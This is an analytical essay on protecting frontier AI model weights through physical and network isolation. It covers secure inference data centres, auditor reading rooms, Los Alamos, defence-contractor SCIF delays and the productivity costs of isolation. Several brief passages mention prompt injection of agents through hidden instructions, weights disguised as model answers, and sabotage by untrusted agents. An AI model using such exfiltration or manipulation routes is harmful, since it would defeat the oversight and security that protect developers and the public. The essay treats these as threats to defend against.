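A device ban is much less burdensome if few people need to enter the rooms where it applies. Anthropic's plan to isolate some finished models before it isolates research is a step in this direction. RAND's secure inference data centre goes further by putting the model in a building that almost nobody enters. A proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, would instead give outside auditors a secure room where they could examine a model without receiving a copy.

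### A data centre with one job

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. The design RAND published in August 2026 would protect the model's algorithms and its users' data as well as the weights.

The design divides the site's computers into partitions, so an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically reach the rest. Data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, control what passes between separated systems. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fibre and only a light sensor at the other, so no software fault can make data flow backwards.

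RAND also wants engineers to formally verify the rules by which partitions exchange data. This means proving mathematically that the rules always hold, whereas testing can try only some cases. But a proof covers only what engineers specify, so a proof that a program never sends the weights over a cable does not rule out a leak through a chip's radio emissions. Each extra feature also needs its own proof, so RAND calls for as few features as possible, from the first concept down to the circuits.

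In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young made similar choices for an AI data centre that has to withstand attacks by a state. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps involved in running the site, and then cut every step and feature it could do without. Their design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few physical inputs and as few people on site as possible. They compare it to a factory, and they think adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential.

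A site like this makes a device ban much easier to enforce. Custom servers don't need radios, so nobody has to argue about whether a Wi-Fi card counts as disabled. If five technicians enter and leave once a day, guards can spend five minutes on each search and finish in under an hour. Searching the 300 office workers in the earlier example took almost seven hours.

The chips still emit radio waves, so the site would need shielding or enough land to keep eavesdroppers away. Both are easier to provide at a new site in the countryside than in a San Francisco office.

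### One request in, one answer out

If a disaster agency wanted the model at a site built from these parts to draft an evacuation plan, the agency's computer would probably encrypt the request and send it through an inbound diode. A computer in the receiving partition would decrypt it, check that it was plain text of a permitted length, and pass it to the partition with the weights. The model would write an answer there, using software that on-site technicians could not change. Another partition would check the answer's length and format before sending it out through a second diode.

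The agency might have to wait. An inbound diode cannot carry a confirmation back, so the sender has to send the request twice or include extra data that lets the receiver repair errors. Comer and Young accept intermittent service with delays. RAND recommends its own design for emergency response, national security and pilot projects, but a service with long delays would be better suited to planning for a flood than to directing ambulances during one.

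Because one diode carries requests in and the other carries answers out, an attacker could hide instructions in a request and read the result in the answer. A diode controls which way data flows but not what the data contains, so malicious software could also disguise pieces of the weights as answers. The site's security therefore depends heavily on the checks between the diodes.

A cap on outgoing data protects a specialised service far better than a popular chatbot, because a service with fewer users needs to send out less data. If a site sends out 10,000 answers a day of 2 kilobytes each, a thief who could use every byte would need about 137 years to copy a one-terabyte model, or 14 years if a tenth of the file were enough. A consumer service that sends out a billion such answers a day would release a terabyte every 12 hours.

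Checks on the outbound link also help only if nearly all data leaves through it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) makes this point about network taps, devices that could intercept an AI site's traffic to check whether its owner is obeying an international agreement. A forgotten maintenance cable would let data bypass either a tap or a diode.

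Fixed software helps with another problem. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might steal data from AI chips by combining operations that are each harmless and authorised. As one remedy, they consider running only programs that engineers have checked both separately and in combination. This is realistic for a site that only answers requests, but much less so for a research cluster that runs new programs every day. However, faults in fixed software, including security flaws, take longer to correct.

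RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for many uses. It says companies could build such a site today with proven technology, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. The running costs and delays will be hard to judge until somebody builds one.

The site also protects only the copy of the weights inside it. The company trained the model elsewhere, and a thief will look for the least protected copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights in a few physical locations during both training and deployment, perhaps the data centre where the company trained it and a few others. The aim is to let inspectors monitor every use of the model, which they cannot do if unknown copies exist. For a company worried about theft, the same arrangement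 would mean deleting weights from researchers' laptops before paying for a highly secure site.

### A reading room for auditors

An outside auditor looking for hidden flaws in a model may want to study its internal workings, not just its answers, and that requires access to the weights. But a company that sends an auditor the weights can no longer control who copies them.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish (2024), in *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, propose bringing the auditor to the model instead. Volkov and Ladish work at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, and Schroeder de Witt at the University of Oxford. They begin with two leaks. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, reportedly leaked by an employee of one of the companies Mistral had shared it with. Meta had planned to release LLaMA gradually to researchers and partners, but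 it leaked a week after its announcement.

They expect companies to respond by limiting outsiders to sending requests and reading answers, perhaps with a cap on the number of requests. This protects the weights but makes audits shallow. Auditors who cannot see inside a model are less reliable at finding biases or inputs that make it misbehave. These auditors also can't compute gradients, which measure how a small change inside the model would affect its output. Most research on a model's internal workings requires gradients.

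In the proposed reading room, auditors would hand over their phones and belongings at the door and then work freely with full access to the model. The room would have sound and radio shielding and armed guards, and staff would regularly search it for devices left behind. Nobody could take paper or memory sticks in or out.

The leaks are imperfect examples, as Volkov and colleagues admit, because Mistral had shared its model with partners that were developing applications. Those partners could not have run a product from a reading room. Some people also suspected that one of the leaks was deliberate, and a reading room cannot stop an owner from releasing its own model.

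Volkov and colleagues believe the rooms could easily be worth the money in cities with many AI companies or at universities, some of which already have SCIFs, but they leave a detailed cost calculation for later. They also suggest temporary rooms that a company could set up when needed. They ask whether working in such a room would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 per cent, by half or by a factor of ten. A four-week audit would then take five, eight or forty weeks. A company could plan for a five-week audit, but it might well release its next model before a forty-week audit finished.

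As a softer alternative, they suggest laptops that can only connect to the company's systems and have no USB ports, printer or video output. The company could watch for unusual activity and lock a laptop remotely. This would prevent someone from downloading a model, but not from photographing the screen at home, as happened in the TSMC case.

The only visible reader comment on the proposal is broadly supportive. The commenter says Defense Department policy staff tend to assume AI developers will eventually use SCIFs, but is unsure whether that assumption comes from experience or just habit.

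A more practical difficulty is that the findings have to leave the room to be useful, so somebody must first check the auditors' notes for secrets. Volkov and colleagues do not set out a procedure for this. A page of plain text holds about 3 kilobytes, which is enough for dozens of encryption keys or a description of a secret training method. If the company does the checking, it could remove embarrassing findings and claim that they were secrets.

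One way to limit both kinds of abuse is to agree in advance on what information may leave. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes such an arrangement for parties that distrust each other, in which one side puts evidence into a secure environment and only a disclosure in an agreed format comes out. An auditor and a company could similarly agree on a list of tests and release only the scores. But a good auditor may discover something that nobody thought to list, so they would also need a third party to settle disputes over anything else the auditor wants to report.

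| | Secure inference data centre | Auditors' reading room |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters | A few maintenance staff; users stay outside | Outside auditors |
| How often | As rarely as the equipment allows | Daily during an audit, then not until the next one |
| What leaves | A stream of answers | The auditors' findings, and whatever they remember |
| Who inspects it | Mostly automated checks on the way out | Guards for objects; a reviewer for the findings |

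The auditors are a greater risk to research secrets than the maintenance staff, because auditors have to understand the model to do their work. Some will later audit a competitor, so the company has to rely on contracts and on choosing auditors carefully.

The reading room would also conflict with the SL5 Standard. Volkov and colleagues want auditors to work as they please, but in a Weight Enclave they could run only tested and signed code, so an auditor might wait days to try a new idea. Someone with the company's highest clearance would have to escort the auditor all day, which is awkward for an independent inspection. A company could give auditors a separate copy of the model on machines with no outgoing connection. Untested code would then be less dangerous, because its results could leave only with the auditors. The company would have to pay for the extra hardware and guard another copy.

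### Could training work this way?

Like inference, a large training run takes in a lot of data but needs to send out very little. Engineers mainly need to see whether the model is improving and whether the machines are working. A status feed of one kilobyte a second would total about 32 gigabytes a year, or roughly 3 per cent of a one-terabyte model. This is below the 5 per cent a year in RAND's example for SL4.

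Incoming data is harder to make safe. An inbound diode does not stop poisoned training data. The SL5 Standard requires companies to hold external data in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably detect poisoning by a sophisticated attacker. Training runs also crash or become unstable, and thousands of expensive chips may sit idle if every repair must first be tested and signed.

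Training across several sites would be even harder, because the SL5 Standard requires large transfers between Weight Enclaves to be made on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues say this may make such training infeasible. They speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, could get around the problem by exchanging updates once a day on physical media. Couriers would then regularly carry some of the company's most sensitive data between buildings.

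Experiments are a much worse fit for a sealed site than a single long training run. Suppose 200 researchers each want to run two new pieces of code a day. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each piece, the company needs 100 hours of review a day, or about 13 full-time reviewers, not counting any formal proofs. The SL5 Standard avoids this by letting most experiments run outside the Weight Enclaves, but still in Red Zones, where the device ban applies.

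A company could try to move experiments out of the restricted area. Researchers would develop methods on small models that are hardly worth stealing, then send the finished code to a sealed site for the main training run. IBM's experience with a language model for processor designers suggests a limit to this approach. *Customizing a Large Language Model for VHDL Design of High-Performance Microprocessors* (2025) reports that the team could not develop the model outside a secure environment and then move it in, because the model's usefulness depended on training with secret chip designs. The team instead worked in a private, secured part of IBM's cloud.

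A frontier company that trains mostly on public text would not have quite the same problem, but its small experiments would still expose the kind of algorithmic insights Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe. Moving experiments outside therefore makes sense only for a company that cares much more about its weights than about its methods.

People also tend to find ways around isolation that interferes with their work. Jarrah writes in a forum comment that air gaps can work for networks that need little data in or out, but that even specialists in industrial control systems advised against them. Staff end up having to bridge the gap, often with USB drives that the company does not control. AI research needs far more outside data than a factory controller does. Staff would be more likely to follow a ban on USB drives if the company also gave them a fast, official way to bring data in.

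AI agents may reduce the number of people who need to enter the Red Zone. The SL5 Standard anticipates models that design and run experiments themselves, in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves. One researcher could then supervise work that once took a team. But each person who still entered the Red Zone would see more of the company's research, and the company would also have to guard against sabotage by the agents.

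Better hardware could shrink the restricted area from a building to the equipment that holds the weights. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth in importance among possible security projects. They ranked confidential computing, which protects data in hardware while a computer is using it, fourth. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, have worked on a version of confidential computing that keeps data encrypted except inside servers that can be verified as trustworthy.

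If such a module could resist physical attack, which today's commercial AI chips cannot, a technician who smuggled a phone into the machine room would find nothing readable to copy. Researchers who study a model's internal workings would have little use for a module that only accepts requests and returns answers, because they need the access it is meant to prevent. They would still have to leave their phones outside and work in a restricted room.

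## How isolation affects research teams

No frontier AI company is known to have published a measurement of how much slower its researchers work in a room without phones, video calls or the internet. Anthropic's planned test left out the physical controls. The best evidence comes from a wartime laboratory that had to invent something in secret, and from American defence contractors who use secure rooms today.

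### Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. In his memoirs he called compartmentalisation the heart of security and said people should know only what their own jobs required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, thought his scientists could not design the weapon that way, because solving one group's problem often depended on another group's work. Groves let them talk fairly freely inside the laboratory, including at a weekly colloquium. In return they lived behind a fence on a remote plateau, with censored mail and restricted travel.

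The physicist Richard Feynman later described leading a group of young Army engineers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them. By Feynman's account, the group had finished three problems in the previous nine months and then finished nine in the next three, a ninefold increase in speed. His account is weak evidence for the size of the effect, because he was remembering events 30 years earlier and the group also changed its methods at the time. But he said the engineers invented many of the improvements themselves once they understood the purpose.

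Compartmentalization could also be dangerous. Feynman described visiting the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where staff stored enriched material without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to insist on telling them.

In the summer of 1944, Los Alamos found that its plutonium would not work in the bomb it had planned, and within weeks it reorganised around implosion, a much harder design. Historians generally credit open discussion with helping the laboratory make this change, though the effect of openness is difficult to separate from that of money, talent and the war.

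The fence around Los Alamos did not stop spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the theoretical division, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on information. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American design in 1949. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage.

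Stricter compartments would probably have reduced what each spy knew, but all three worked on implosion and would still have had secrets to leak. Fuchs had already leaked information from an earlier, more compartmentalised job in New York. The spies relied on memory, sketches and handwritten notes, so a ban on recording devices would have made little difference.

The SL5 Standard is closer to Oppenheimer's arrangement than to Groves's, since researchers inside a Red Zone can talk to one another. The highest insight level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe is harsher than either. Researchers would face travel restrictions and live on site, much as people did at Los Alamos, but they would have no colloquium, and nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this separation would be particularly hard in AI,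 where researchers often combine ideas from several areas.

In *Security*, Thiergart said that at AI companies the compartmentalisation typical of American secret programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that frontier engineers would not move to the desert to live beside a data centre. Many physicists did move to Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1943, but they were doing war work and could not take a similar job at a nearby company.

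### Waiting for a secure room

Modern defence contractors offer a less dramatic comparison. The most detailed recent account is the *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. MITRE staff gathered evidence from 105 organisations between July and November 2025, using interviews, questionnaires and focus groups. The report also gives a figure of 6,734 companies, but nearly all of these were counted because a participating association or security provider represents them.

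The report mixes questionnaire figures with complaints, and the complaints are usually worse.

| Problem | Questionnaire answers | What people said in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to share someone else's SCIF | 10 weeks on average, from four companies | Up to a year |
| Approval to share a room for special-access programmes, which have extra restrictions | 16.6 weeks on average, from seven companies | Approval is too slow to rely on |
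| Accreditation of a new SCIF | No figure | Several months to more than a year |
| Connection to SIPRNet, the military's secret network | No figure | Often two years |

The questionnaire figures seem to conflict with each other and with the interviews. MITRE gives 52 weeks as the longest approval time for both kinds of room, but four waits that average 10 weeks total only 40, so none of them can have lasted 52. The 52-week figure may come from a separate question about each company's worst case. Interviewees described sharing as uncommon, although 67 per cent of companies in the questionnaire had an active agreement to share a SCIF.

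Contractors said that delays left cleared engineers unable to start work in rooms that were ready to use. Some leased temporary space or drove staff to distant sites. One programme built a new server room, with its own ventilation and power, rather than keep waiting for permission to share a room in the same building. A customer offered one company a shielded room, but the agency that oversees contractors' security refused to allow it, so the company had to build its own.

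The Pentagon told MITRE that it has enough SCIF space overall. MITRE did not check this, but if it is true, the problem is getting access to that space. Access to a room may not be enough either, because some people with the right clearance could use a shared room but could not log in to the network they needed.

Much of this delay comes from agencies that disagree with one another. One contractor said its review took three times as long as another site's, although the documents were the same, because a different regional office wanted different evidence. An AI company that certified its own Red Zones under the SL5 Standard would avoid that problem. It could still repeat the mistake about networks, for example if a researcher visiting San Francisco from the London office had no account there.

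The most worrying finding for security is that restrictions can lead staff to adopt risky workarounds. SIPRNet filters often block services that contractors need. Several interviewees said that staff responded by carrying classified media from place to place, which creates more opportunities for loss or theft. An AI company's air gap could have the same effect.

MITRE's figures on secure rooms measure how long people wait for one. Someone who waits ten weeks may do other useful work in the meantime, so an AI company cannot tell from the figures how much slower its research would be.

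Vetting also causes delays. Thiergart considers US government clearances too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many foreign citizens. The SL5 Standard's private sensitivity levels still require a long disclosure form modelled on the government's, interviews with referees for the top two levels, and a new check every 13 months for the highest. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard.

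Suppose a team of 200 hires 40 people a year and vetting takes three months. The new employees would spend a combined ten person-years waiting or working under escort, which is 5 per cent of the team's annual working time. A company could avoid some of this by vetting people before they start, but good candidates might accept another job in the meantime.

### A researcher's day in a Red Zone

A researcher at a company that followed the SL5 Standard would start the day by leaving their phone and watch in a locker and passing through the vestibule. They would then work at a desk with a wired workstation that has no internet connection.

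The researcher may want to read a paper that came out the day before. The paper must first pass screening in the staging area, because the rule covers everything a model might read, not only training data. If the screening software flags the paper, it stays in quarantine, possibly until a person reviews it. Getting a new paper, which takes seconds in an ordinary office, could require a request that takes a day.

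Trying out an idea in code is easier when the code does not need direct access to protected weights. Work on a model's internals has to happen inside a Weight Enclave, where researchers cannot code interactively and must wait for approval of each program.

Requiring approval for each attempt could be a severe restriction, because programmers usually find a fault by making many small changes. A fix that needs ten five-minute attempts takes less than an hour in an interactive session, but more than two and a half working days if each attempt also requires a two-hour wait for approval. Researchers could test on a small public model outside the enclave first, but some faults appear only in the large model.

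In the afternoon, the researcher might want to discuss a result with a colleague in another city. They can write to each other over the company's encrypted link, but cannot have a video call. They could both leave their Red Zones and call from ordinary meeting rooms, but then they could not talk about protected work. If an experiment crashes that night, the researcher cannot check it from home.

The forum post *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes other, less visible drawbacks. Researchers would see fewer results from other teams and have fewer colleagues to consult. Security software might lock someone's workspace by mistake, and they would have to wait for a person to unlock it. Internal replacements for popular public software would have more undiscovered faults, because fewer people use them.

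The post also argues that safety research may suffer more than other research. Much of it consists of testing the newest model in many ways, and strict security limits how many people can do this and which experiments they can run. The post offers no measurements. It still calls the drawbacks "a minimal price to pay" for developing a technology that could cause extreme harm.

### What the door costs

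Suppose 200 people each cross the barrier six times a day: they arrive, go out and back for lunch, go out and back for one phone break, and leave. If each crossing takes five minutes, including the locker and the vestibule, the team loses 100 hours a day. With eight-hour days, that is 6.25 per cent of the team's working time, or the work of 12 or 13 people.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

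| Time per crossing | 4 crossings a day | 6 crossings a day | 10 crossings a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.7% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| 5 minutes | 4.2% | 6.25% | 10.4% |
| 10 minutes | 8.3% | 12.5% | 20.8% |

Queues could easily push a team into the bottom row. If a single vestibule admits one person every 15 seconds and all 200 people arrive together, the last person waits 50 minutes to get in. A second vestibule would halve that wait, and staggered working hours would reduce it further.

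The calculation leaves out nearly everything else in the researcher's day, including screening delays, slow debugging and missed conversations. It also excludes the time people need to refocus after an interruption and the cost of guards and construction. It can't account for researchers who quit or never apply.

The figure may be too high. People in an ordinary office also lose time walking to lunch and checking their phones, and a room without phones may be a better place to concentrate. A company would need to compare similar teams inside and outside a Red Zone to find out whether better concentration makes up for any of the lost time.

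### The case against accepting isolation

Many people in the industry doubt that AI companies will accept this kind of isolation. A company that isolated its researchers would slow down while its rivals did not, and some of its best people could leave for those rivals within weeks. On this view, isolation by one responsible company could make theft of the world's best model more likely, because that model might then belong to whichever company cared least about security.

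The benefit may also be short-lived. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* supports strict security, but its author expects that if AI advances very quickly, several other groups will match the leading company within a year or so, even without stealing from it. In that case, a company might accept years of disruption to protect a lead it would soon have lost anyway.

AI researchers have had little say in the proposals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 participants, one of whom listed AI research as an area of expertise. Most of the others specialised in security, so they were well placed to judge whether a measure would stop a spy but had less direct experience of how it would affect an experiment.

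### The case for accepting it

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts that security measures that slow research by 10 per cent could hurt one company competing against others. But he thinks the United States would be better off if every American company accepted the slowdown, because the country could keep its lead at 90 per cent of full speed but would lose it if everything were stolen. He also expects the government to insist on strict security eventually, which is another reason for companies to start early.

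The 10 per cent figure is hypothetical, and comparing it with losing everything favours isolation too much, because even the best-protected building will leak some secrets, and a thief who gets all of them still needs chips and skilled staff. But the argument shows why the size of the slowdown matters so much.

Suppose two companies make progress at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If isolation slows the leader by 10 per cent, its lead shrinks by 1.2 months a year and is gone in five years. If isolation halves the leader's speed, the lead lasts only a year. A company just one month ahead would lose its lead in ten months even with the 10 per cent slowdown. Frontier companies are often about that close, so each has a strong reason to wait for the others to isolate first. A rule that applied to all of them would mostly solve this problem among American companies, but not between them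 and companies abroad.

A company can also compare the cost of isolation with what it might lose if a model were stolen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If each of the 200 researchers costs the company $1 million a year, the time lost at the door is worth $12.5 million a year. If a theft would cost the company $500 million, the ban would pay for itself by cutting the annual chance of such a theft by 2.5 percentage points.

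The true threshold is higher if the other costs of isolation are large. It is also higher because the company would still have its model after a theft and might not lose the full $500 million. But the calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. Gekker and colleagues warn that someone with stolen weights could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model, and that theft by a rival state could erase years of technological advantage. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than the public interest requires.

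Researchers have accepted secrecy that they first rejected. Aschenbrenner recalls that when physicists wanted to stop publishing work on nuclear fission, their colleague Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Leo Szilard campaigned for secrecy, which most physicists initially rejected but eventually accepted. Aschenbrenner also points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could reportedly give it away in an hour's conversation. Both examples show that clever people will work under secrecy. They are weaker evidence that people will accept isolation, because the physicists accepted it in wartime and trading firms don't generally shield their offices against radio signals.

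Measuring how much isolation slows research could narrow the disagreement. If the slowdown were 5 per cent, a company with a comfortable lead would have a weak excuse for refusing to isolate its researchers. If it were 50 per cent, isolation would be realistic only for a small group, or for a company whose rivals had to do the same.

### AI agents inside the isolated network

AI tools could make isolation much more bearable for a frontier company than for a defence contractor. At ISL4 and above, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would prohibit coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. Most companies would lose their best assistants, but a frontier company could run its own model in a Weight Enclave and let researchers send it requests from their desks.

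The model could answer many questions that people normally look up on the web. Its knowledge ends with its training data, so it would need a local library for recent work.

Agents could also plan and run experiments while researchers are at lunch or asleep. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a way to do this without moving much data out of the enclave. A powerful model inside it would send out a short plan, and less capable models elsewhere on the isolated network would write the code and run the tests. Researchers would no longer have to start each experiment by hand, so an hour outside would delay the work less.

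This works only if the agents can continue alone. If ten of them stop to ask for permission while their supervisor is out on the phone for half an hour, the team could lose five hours of agent time. Letting a colleague approve routine requests would prevent most of this loss.

Agents will probably also request far more outside papers, data and software than people do, and all of it has to be screened. An attacker can manipulate them by hiding instructions in an ordinary-looking document. The company may also not fully trust its newest model. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that strict security will limit how researchers can use such models, which would reduce the saving just when the models became most useful.

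### Making the room easier to work in

A company can reduce some of these burdens at little expense. In the example with 200 people, each minute cut from a crossing saves 20 hours of working time a day. Lockers, phones and internet terminals should therefore be close to the vestibule, though not against the Red Zone's wall. A receptionist there could take urgent calls and send someone in to fetch the person being called.

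Text chat and shared documents could replace some video calls between sites. A strict inspector might object, because the underlying NIST control also covers collaborative applications. The company should therefore settle whether these tools are allowed before it builds the network. It should also give every researcher an account that works in all of its Red Zones, to avoid the login problem that MITRE found among contractors.

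Local copies of papers, software packages and public datasets would replace much of the web. The cap on outgoing data does not affect these copies, which only come in. The main burden would be screening them, and its size depends on how often the software raises a false alarm. If 1,000 items arrive each day, the software flags 2 per cent, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each flagged item, the company needs five hours of review a day, or 50 hours if the software flags 20 per cent. The standard lets a company review only a sample of quarantined items, but a researcher who needs an item outside the sample may never get it.

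Companies should also avoid putting everything in the Red Zone. MITRE heard of a government contracting office that told staff to mark nearly every outgoing email as controlled information, which slowed communication and made people take the label less seriously. One contractor had to write unclassified documents inside a SCIF. An AI company could keep recruitment, public papers and most product work in ordinary offices. Researchers who do both kinds of work would then have to move between zones more often, unless they did each kind in a separate half of the day.

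Waiting for approval could easily take longer than entering the room. MITRE recommends a single system in which contractors can track their requests for a secret network connection, with a limit of 180 days. Researchers waiting for a program to be signed or a dataset to be screened would need an answer within hours. A company could set such a limit and record how long each request takes, starting with a small team before moving everyone else inside.
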